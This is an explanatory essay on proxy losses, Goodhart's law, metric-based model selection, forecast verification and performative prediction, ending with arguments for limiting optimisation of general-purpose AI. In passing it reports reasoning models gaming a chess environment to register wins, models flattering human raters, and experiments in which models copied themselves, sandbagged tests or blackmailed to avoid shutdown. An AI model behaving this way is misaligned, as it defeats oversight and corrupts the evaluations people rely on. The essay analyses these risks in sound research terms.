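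This distortion occurs because popular items appear in batches more often, and so serve as negatives more often. Unless developers correct for this, the best score for an item is proportional to its probability divided by its share of the negatives. Suppose a shopper has an 8% chance of buying batteries next and a 1% chance of buying a telescope. If batteries make up 8% of the negatives and telescopes 0.1%, the ratios are 1 and 10, so the loss favours ranking the telescope first. Adding negatives drawn evenly from the catalogue reduces the distortion.

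Ranking metrics calculated on the same small batches correlated much better with the catalogue metrics, at +0.90 and +0.95. But among six model designs of nearly equal quality, the two correlations fell to +0.26 and +0.03. A metric that takes little compute may distinguish good runs from bad ones and still be useless for choosing among the best. The study has one author, at Unbox AI, and uses a single retail dataset.

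Jiang and colleagues found that final loss still tracked performance closely (correlation −0.92) among the runs that had mastered drawing, so the result doesn't depend on a few failed runs. But in 90 of 1,953 pairs of runs, the run with the lower loss was no better on either task and worse on one. The weaker correlation early in training matters more in practice, because developers often use early losses to decide which runs to continue. The models had at most 6.7 million parameters, and the researchers disclose that AI tools wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text.

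### Calculate the cost of choosing by loss

Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between models. In the shopping study, changing the number of negatives barely affected recall at the smaller budgets, so choosing a model by its loss may have lowered recall only slightly, even with a correlation of +0.93. Selection regret measures this drop directly. It is the test score of the model a developer would choose by the metric, minus the test score of the model they would choose by the loss.

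Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Value-Monotonicity Matters*, measured both the loss and the goal for models that predict how long patients will survive. Doctors often need to know which patients are at greater risk, so researchers judge these models by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Most developers instead train them on losses such as the Cox loss, which also depend on how far apart the risk scores are.

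Suppose a model orders three pairs in four correctly, with a gap of d between the two scores in every pair. Its C-index is 0.75 for any positive d. Its average Cox loss, treating each pair separately, is

0.75 · ln(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.25 · ln(1 + e^d)

which is 0.56 at d = 1.1 and 1.02 at d = 4. If further training only spreads the scores out, the loss nearly doubles and the ordering stays the same. On one breast cancer dataset, the Cox loss on validation data drifted upwards while the C-index improved.

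The researchers compared standard losses with their own, a smoothed version of 1 minus the C-index. On 18 datasets, from clinical records to brain scans, they measured how closely each loss tracked the C-index over the second half of training. They reversed the sign of the loss, so a correlation of +1 means agreement. Their loss had an average correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the C-index, compared with −0.11 to 0.53 for the standard losses. The high figures are expected, since their loss is nearly the same as the metric. Their loss did not produce clearly better models, as the best standard losses gave a similar C-index.

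The regret figures are more useful. Choosing a saved version of the model by the new loss never lowered the C-index by more than 0.011. The other losses lowered it only a little on average, but in the worst cases one lowered it by 0.08 and another by 0.11. The difference between random and perfect ordering is 0.5. So a weak correlation was often harmless but occasionally led to a considerably worse choice, and the developers of a new model wouldn't know in advance which case they were in.

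Choosing a version of a model by the target metric is not always safer than choosing by the loss. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, using three training losses and three target metrics. It compared each chosen version with the best one that had occurred at any point in training. When training ran to the end, choosing by the metric often did as well as choosing by a loss, or better. When the same measure also decided when to stop, the metric sometimes did worse, and no measure was best in every case.

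A likely reason is that metrics such as accuracy move in steps. Training stopped after 20 passes through the data without an improvement, and a tie did not count as an improvement. The smallest dataset left about 135 cases for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 0.7 percentage points. A model's loss could fall steadily for 20 passes without the model getting one more case right. Developers can avoid stopping too early by training for longer and then choosing which version of the model to keep, if they have the resources.

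### Keep a scorer out of training

Comparing a loss with a metric is useful only if the metric is trustworthy. When developers can't measure the goal, they usually substitute a stronger scorer or a set of hidden tests, neither of which is used in training. They plot the substitute's score alongside the training reward and look for the point where the curves diverge, as in the gold-reward experiments.

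A model can still be improving while the gap between the curves grows, so a growing gap is not a reason to stop training. Suppose a coding model's pass rate on its training tests rises from 70% to 85% and then 95%, while its pass rate on hidden tests goes from 65% to 70% and then 66%. The gap grew from 5 points to 15 in the first step, even though the model improved. Training did harm only in the second step, when the hidden pass rate fell.

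Detecting a fall in the pass rate on hidden tasks takes more tasks than developers might expect. If two versions are each tested on a separate set of 200 tasks and pass about 60% of them, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is about 5 percentage points, so a real drop of 4 points could easily be mistaken for noise. With 2,000 tasks per version, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Testing both versions on the same tasks usually reduces it further.

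The hidden scorer must also make different mistakes from the training scorer. For example, two reward models trained on the same people's choices may both reward padding, in which case both scores will rise while the answers get worse. Similarly, hidden tests may omit the same requirement as the visible tests if the same programmer wrote both. Tests written by another team, or an expert review of a sample of the highest-scoring answers, are more likely to reveal the problem.

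### When a check becomes a target

A check is informative because training has not favoured models that score well on it because of its errors. Once developers optimise the check, training starts to favour such models, and the check becomes another proxy.

Choosing the model with the top score on hidden tests is enough to inflate that score, even if no model was trained on those tests, as with the thousand random forests. If a team has 100 versions of a model, each with a true pass rate of 60%, the best of them on 200 hidden tasks will score about 69% on average, provided the errors are independent. To find out how good the winner is, the team needs tests it has not used for any choice. The winners among the 120 thunderstorm networks also need testing on new data, because the researchers ranked them on the data they used to choose which to study further.

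A model can also pass other checks without forecasting well. A model trained to match the power spectrum can fill in missing detail with noise of the right strength, as FastNet's honeycomb patterns did by accident. The test for hedging essentially measures correlation, which doesn't change when a forecast is multiplied by ten. A model trained on correlation alone could therefore predict winds that are far too strong and still pass.

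Even the hand calculation becomes less useful if a developer keeps trying losses until the toy example looks right. On the map with storms at 30% of points, a forecast probability of 55% gets the best FSS, and that exaggeration might seem tolerable. With storms at 1% of points, the best-scoring probability is 10%, ten times the true chance.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* combines its six measures into a single score and proposes using the framework to judge new model designs before training. The ranking of the ten models hardly depended on how the researchers weighted the measures, which is reassuring for models not built with this score in mind. But this doesn't show that the ranking would hold if developers designed models to score well.

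Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when developers optimise a diagnostic. Many designers of models that both interpret and generate images try to reduce gradient conflict, which occurs when the two tasks pull the parameters in opposite directions. The researchers suppressed this conflict in steps. At complete suppression, the measured conflict fell to zero, but average accuracy on the two tasks changed by only 0.002, far less than the variation between random seeds. A developer who measured only the conflict would therefore have recorded a complete success. These small models had little conflict to begin with, so larger models might respond differently.

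## Forecast verification and general-purpose AI training compared

Meteorologists routinely score forecasts against later observations, a practice they call forecast verification. For example, they check a forecast of rain for Thursday against whether it rained that day. Developers of general-purpose AI (models that do many kinds of task on request, such as large language models) can seldom check outputs this way. If a chatbot advises a user to change careers, no later observation settles whether the advice was good. Mathematical proofs and code are intermediate cases, because software can check them.

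| Question | Weather forecasting | Proofs and code | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers later observe the outcome? | Yes, within days | Yes, but only what the checker covers | For some requests |
| Do they have a formula for the best output under the loss? | Yes | No, but a checker can recognise a passing one | For next-token loss, yes; for learned rewards, not a very useful one |
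| Can they list and measure the properties they want? | Mostly | Those they write into the theorem or tests | Only some |
| Does the output change the outcome that decides its score? | Hardly ever | Rarely | Often, through the people who use it |
| Can the model act on the scorer? | No | Sometimes, through faults in the test environment | Yes, for instance by flattering a human judge |
| Does optimisation have a natural stopping point? | Yes, the true probabilities under a proper score | Yes, a proof or program that passes | None that anyone can identify beforehand |

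Weather observations are imperfect too. Subich and colleagues scored GraphCast against ECMWF's analyses, which are themselves estimates of the weather. But GraphCast's forecasts didn't influence those estimates, so the model couldn't improve its score by changing them. A chatbot's answers can influence the people who rate them, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

A formula for the best output lets developers predict a fault before they see it. The formula for squared error explained why weather maps blur and suggested the loss that sharpened GraphCast. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the penalty's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 0.1 and the reward model scores a padded answer 0.41 above an equally good short one, the padded answer's probability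 relative to the short one grows about 60-fold. The formula shows how strongly training amplifies an error in r, but r comes from a large neural network, and developers still have to find the answers that it scores too highly.

Forecasters also have a fairly complete list of what they want from a map. Maier and colleagues point out that people and cultures differ in how they interpret even widely shared values, such as truthfulness.

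### Tasks that software can check

A proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, and once it accepts one there is little left to optimise. The remaining risk is that the theorem is misstated. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works, but requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

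The model may also be able to tamper with the checker. Software can easily tell whether a chess program has won, but Maier and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a strong chess engine. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win when they were unlikely to win by legal play. Proofs and code therefore resemble weather forecasting only when the checker covers the whole goal and the model can't tamper with it.

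Formal verification proves that a program has a specified property for every permitted input, without waiting to check outcomes. Alan Turing did this by hand in 1949 for a program that calculates factorials. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a complete proof of correctness is unrealistic for a network that recognises cats, because nobody can define that task mathematically. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, such as that a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right when another approaches from the left.

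For example, a very small network might compute max(0, 2x + 1). If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x + 1 is between 1 and 3, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing. This proves that the output stays between 1 and 3 for infinitely many inputs, which no number of test runs could establish. But the proof doesn't show that this property matters. A rain model could be proven never to forecast a negative amount and still forecast 3 mm on every rain day.

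### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change people's behaviour but not the weather. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning theory, calling a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict.

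*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples of predictions that influence what they predict. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service's prediction that a road will be empty attracts drivers to that road, which makes the prediction less accurate.

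Suppose the traffic service publishes a chance p of a jam, and drivers respond so that the actual chance is 0.9 − 0.8p. If it publishes 10%, the actual chance is 82%, but if it publishes 50%, the actual chance is also 50%. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a forecast matching the outcome it produces exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. A service that starts at 10% and retrains on its latest data would next publish 82%, 24% and 70%, and eventually settle at 50%. If drivers reacted more strongly, with a number above 1 in place of 0.8, the swings would grow. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general version of this condition, in which retraining converges if the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model.

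Calibrated forecasts can still be poor ones. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a learning algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts, however people respond to them, if the outcomes lie in a bounded range. He then gives an example in which the actual chance of an event is one percentage point lower than the forecast if the forecast is above 50%, and one point higher otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and very slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but her expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Publishing 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.01.

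Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower the loss, which they call learning and steering. Write D(φ) for the data that arise while the current model φ is in use, and D(θ) for the data that a new model θ would cause. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is how well the new model fits present conditions, and the bracket is the effect of changing them. In Perdomo's example, the current model's published forecast is 50% and the new model's is 0%. On the current data, the new model has an error of 0.51, compared with 0.25 for the current model. Publishing the new forecast changes the outcome, which lowers the new model's error by 0.50, to 0.01. If the event is a bank run, a forecast of 0% nearly prevents it and a forecast of 100% nearly guarantees it, but both have the same squared error, so the loss gives the forecaster no reason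 to prefer preventing the run.

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts on the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that without this assumption, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast has a limited effect on them, they can design scoring rules whose best report is as close as desired to one that matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is made. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

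### An accurate model that harms patients

Performative effects can also make a harmful model look successful. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

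The table adds invented numbers. Half the patients have each kind of tumour, and treatment makes no difference to survival for slow-growing ones.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

The policy widened the gap between the groups, so AUC (the ranking measure from the section on surrogate losses, with ties counted as half) rises. A calibration check would show a problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining, the new model will correctly predict 30%, which gives the hospital even more reason to withhold treatment. To discover the harm, the hospital needs to compare survival with and without the model.

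Conversely, a model that prompts doctors to treat high-risk patients successfully can look less accurate afterwards, because those patients no longer have the bad outcomes it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the kind of model they study is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has changed no outcomes and was useless for deciding treatment. Their proofs cover a simplified setting with a single yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. In simulations, some models caused harm while their AUC rose, even without extreme treatment effects.

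*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, cautions against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under another name. The hospital example shows why, since the harm occurs even if nobody optimised AUC. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to influence the outcome. Doctors, for example, usually want to prevent the illnesses they predict. Weather forecasts are therefore easier to verify than forecasts about people, and verifying some forecasts is more like evaluating a chatbot than evaluating GraphCast.

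### An argument for limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues argue that the gaps between training and intent make a limit necessary for general-purpose AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training never fully satisfies its objective, because approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are never all zero.
2. The objective never fully states what its developers intend.
3. Under strong optimisation these gaps can turn progress into harm, and nobody can locate the turning point beforehand.
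4. Developers therefore need a principled limit. They could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that optimisation can't go beyond a certain point.

They leave out performative effects because they consider the research too preliminary, though they expect such effects to grow as AI systems become more influential.

The first step is correct but establishes little. A weather model with an excess squared error of 0.01 fails to satisfy its objective, and so does one with an excess of 20, but only the second error matters much to anyone using the forecast. Optimisation error can even protect against a bad objective, and stopping training early deliberately increases it.

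The second step is hard to dispute for general-purpose AI, but a loss can differ from the goal and still lead to the right model, as log loss does when the goal is accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes is one reason for concern. Including every attribute isn't a complete remedy, since *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds a condition under which some proxies that depend on all of them are catastrophic.

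The third step relies on theorems about the tail of the error, ξ. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that these hold only for specific families of distributions, but they call a strong Goodhart effect a plausible default because the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. That is a reason to suspect a heavy tail, but nobody has measured the tail for a general-purpose model.

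Maier and colleagues also state the condition for safety too strictly. They write that ξ must have a thinner tail than G to avoid a strong effect, but G still rose in the earlier example with normally distributed errors, where the tails were equal. Even with a heavy tail, the average G can't fall below its starting value unless the errors also depend on quality.

Experiments suggest that true reward commonly rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. The gold-reward experiments on language models found the same pattern. But the researchers in these studies had a true or gold reward to compare with the proxy, and a developer with a measure that good could use it to decide when to stop optimising.

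### Correcting course during training

Not knowing the turning point beforehand matters less if developers can notice when they have passed it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a strategy he calls "chill optimization", in which developers optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things start getting worse, build a better proxy and repeat. They only need to know whether G is rising or falling, not its exact value.

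The recommender system from the theory section shows how much this depends on timing. Its total value peaked at 20, then fell to 18.8 and 14.1. A developer who measures total value at each step sees the fall at 18.8 and can go back to the version that scored 20. If the measurements arrive one step late, the developer first sees the fall when the value is already 14.1, below the starting point.

Developers can easily return to an earlier model because they keep saved versions, and OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o within days. A model's effects on the world may be harder to undo. Neth also points out that G may depend on things nobody measures, that it may fall for reasons unrelated to the system, and that the strategy assumes the system will let people switch it off. He still considers this last problem more tractable than constructing the right proxy for every situation.

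Correction also requires some measures that training hasn't optimised. The forum post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that what developers leave out of training determines their ability to measure alignment. It also argues that some measures are more useful in training than held back.

Weather services have a large advantage here because each day brings new weather that no model can have trained on. Developers of general-purpose AI can write new tests and commission new expert reviews, but this is slower and covers less. Repeated correction therefore weakens the third step without removing it. Correction works best for faults that appear quickly, affect things people measure, and can be reversed.

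### From Goodhart's law to loss of control

Maier and colleagues conclude that continued optimisation without a limit is liable to cause an irreversible loss of control. Goodhart's law alone doesn't imply this, since a chatbot that pads its answers has a large ξ but doesn't threaten anyone's control over it.

The missing premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that some sub-goals help with almost any final goal. An AI system with a long task to complete will usually do better if it has more computing power and nobody switches it off. Maier and colleagues argue that training will therefore favour systems that resist control. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on instrumental convergence, and cite philosophers, including David Thorstad, who dispute that it is inevitable. The argument also requires systems that pursue goals over long periods and are capable enough to defeat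 human oversight.

As evidence, they cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere, deliberately underperformed on tests or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. These experiments are more relevant than any theorem about tails. Neth notes that it is unclear how much of the apparent resistance to shutdown is role-play.

This part of the argument depends mostly on instrumental convergence. If it holds for capable systems, light-tailed errors would not make them safe, because even a small difference in final goals could give a system reason to resist correction. If it doesn't hold, heavy-tailed errors would mostly lead to bad work, which can be very harmful but is easier to stop.

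### Whether proxies are what goes wrong

Some philosophers' objections concern whether replacing a goal with a proxy is itself the problem. An example from Neth, who is broadly critical of proxy optimisation, shows how much depends on the circumstances. Suppose people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally. Resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and neither value can be negative. The best total is 6.64, with 3.32 of each. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25.

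If the world starts with 3 each of happiness and beauty, optimising the proxy reduces the total from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so the proxy is better than doing nothing. Optimising for happiness alone is also better than pursuing the true goal if measuring beauty would reduce the total by more than 2.40, the gap between 6.64 and 4.25 before rounding.

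Neth therefore looks for conditions under which a proxy does harm. He criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail for such goals too. His replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If this condition holds, fully optimising a fixed proxy leaves things worse than doing nothing. The condition seems plausible for many things people care about, but the result doesn't show how soon during optimisation the harm begins.

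The forum discussion *The reverse Goodhart problem* describes proxies that err on the safe side by understating improvement. If the proxy is the square root of the true value, for example, quadrupling the true value only doubles the proxy, so results improve more than the score does. On this view, expecting Goodhart's law to cause trouble assumes something specific about human preferences. A commenter objects that such a proxy is cheating, since the developer would have to know the true value to construct it. That seems right in practice, though the example refutes the claim that every proxy fails under optimisation pressure.

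The appropriate remedy depends on the cause of the harm. If an important attribute was left out, measuring it helps more than stopping early. If a system is exploiting a fault in its environment, as in the chess experiment, repairing the environment helps more than stopping early. A general limit on optimisation is most attractive when developers can't tell which problem they have.

### The case for a limit, and where to set it

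The risk of irreversible harm is the best reason to accept a limit despite the gaps in the argument. Suppose another round of training brings a gain of 1 if the proxy still tracks the goal and a loss of L if it doesn't. Continuing is worthwhile on average only if the chance of the loss is below 1/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% if the loss is as large as the gain, and 1% if it is 99 times as large. So someone who thinks loss of control is possible and permanent doesn't need to show that it is the default outcome. Uncertainty about extreme outcomes then favours stopping, particularly if competition would otherwise push developers to continue.

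However, Maier and colleagues don't explain how to choose the limit. A safety margin is a distance from a danger point, which they argue nobody can locate. A developer who stops early may still have gone too far, or may have given up large benefits for nothing. Restricting capacity could be counterproductive if it applied to reward models, since larger ones withstood more optimisation in the gold-reward experiments. There is also no agreed unit for the limit. A cap on KL divergence, for example, would restrict reinforcement learning far more than best-of-n sampling.
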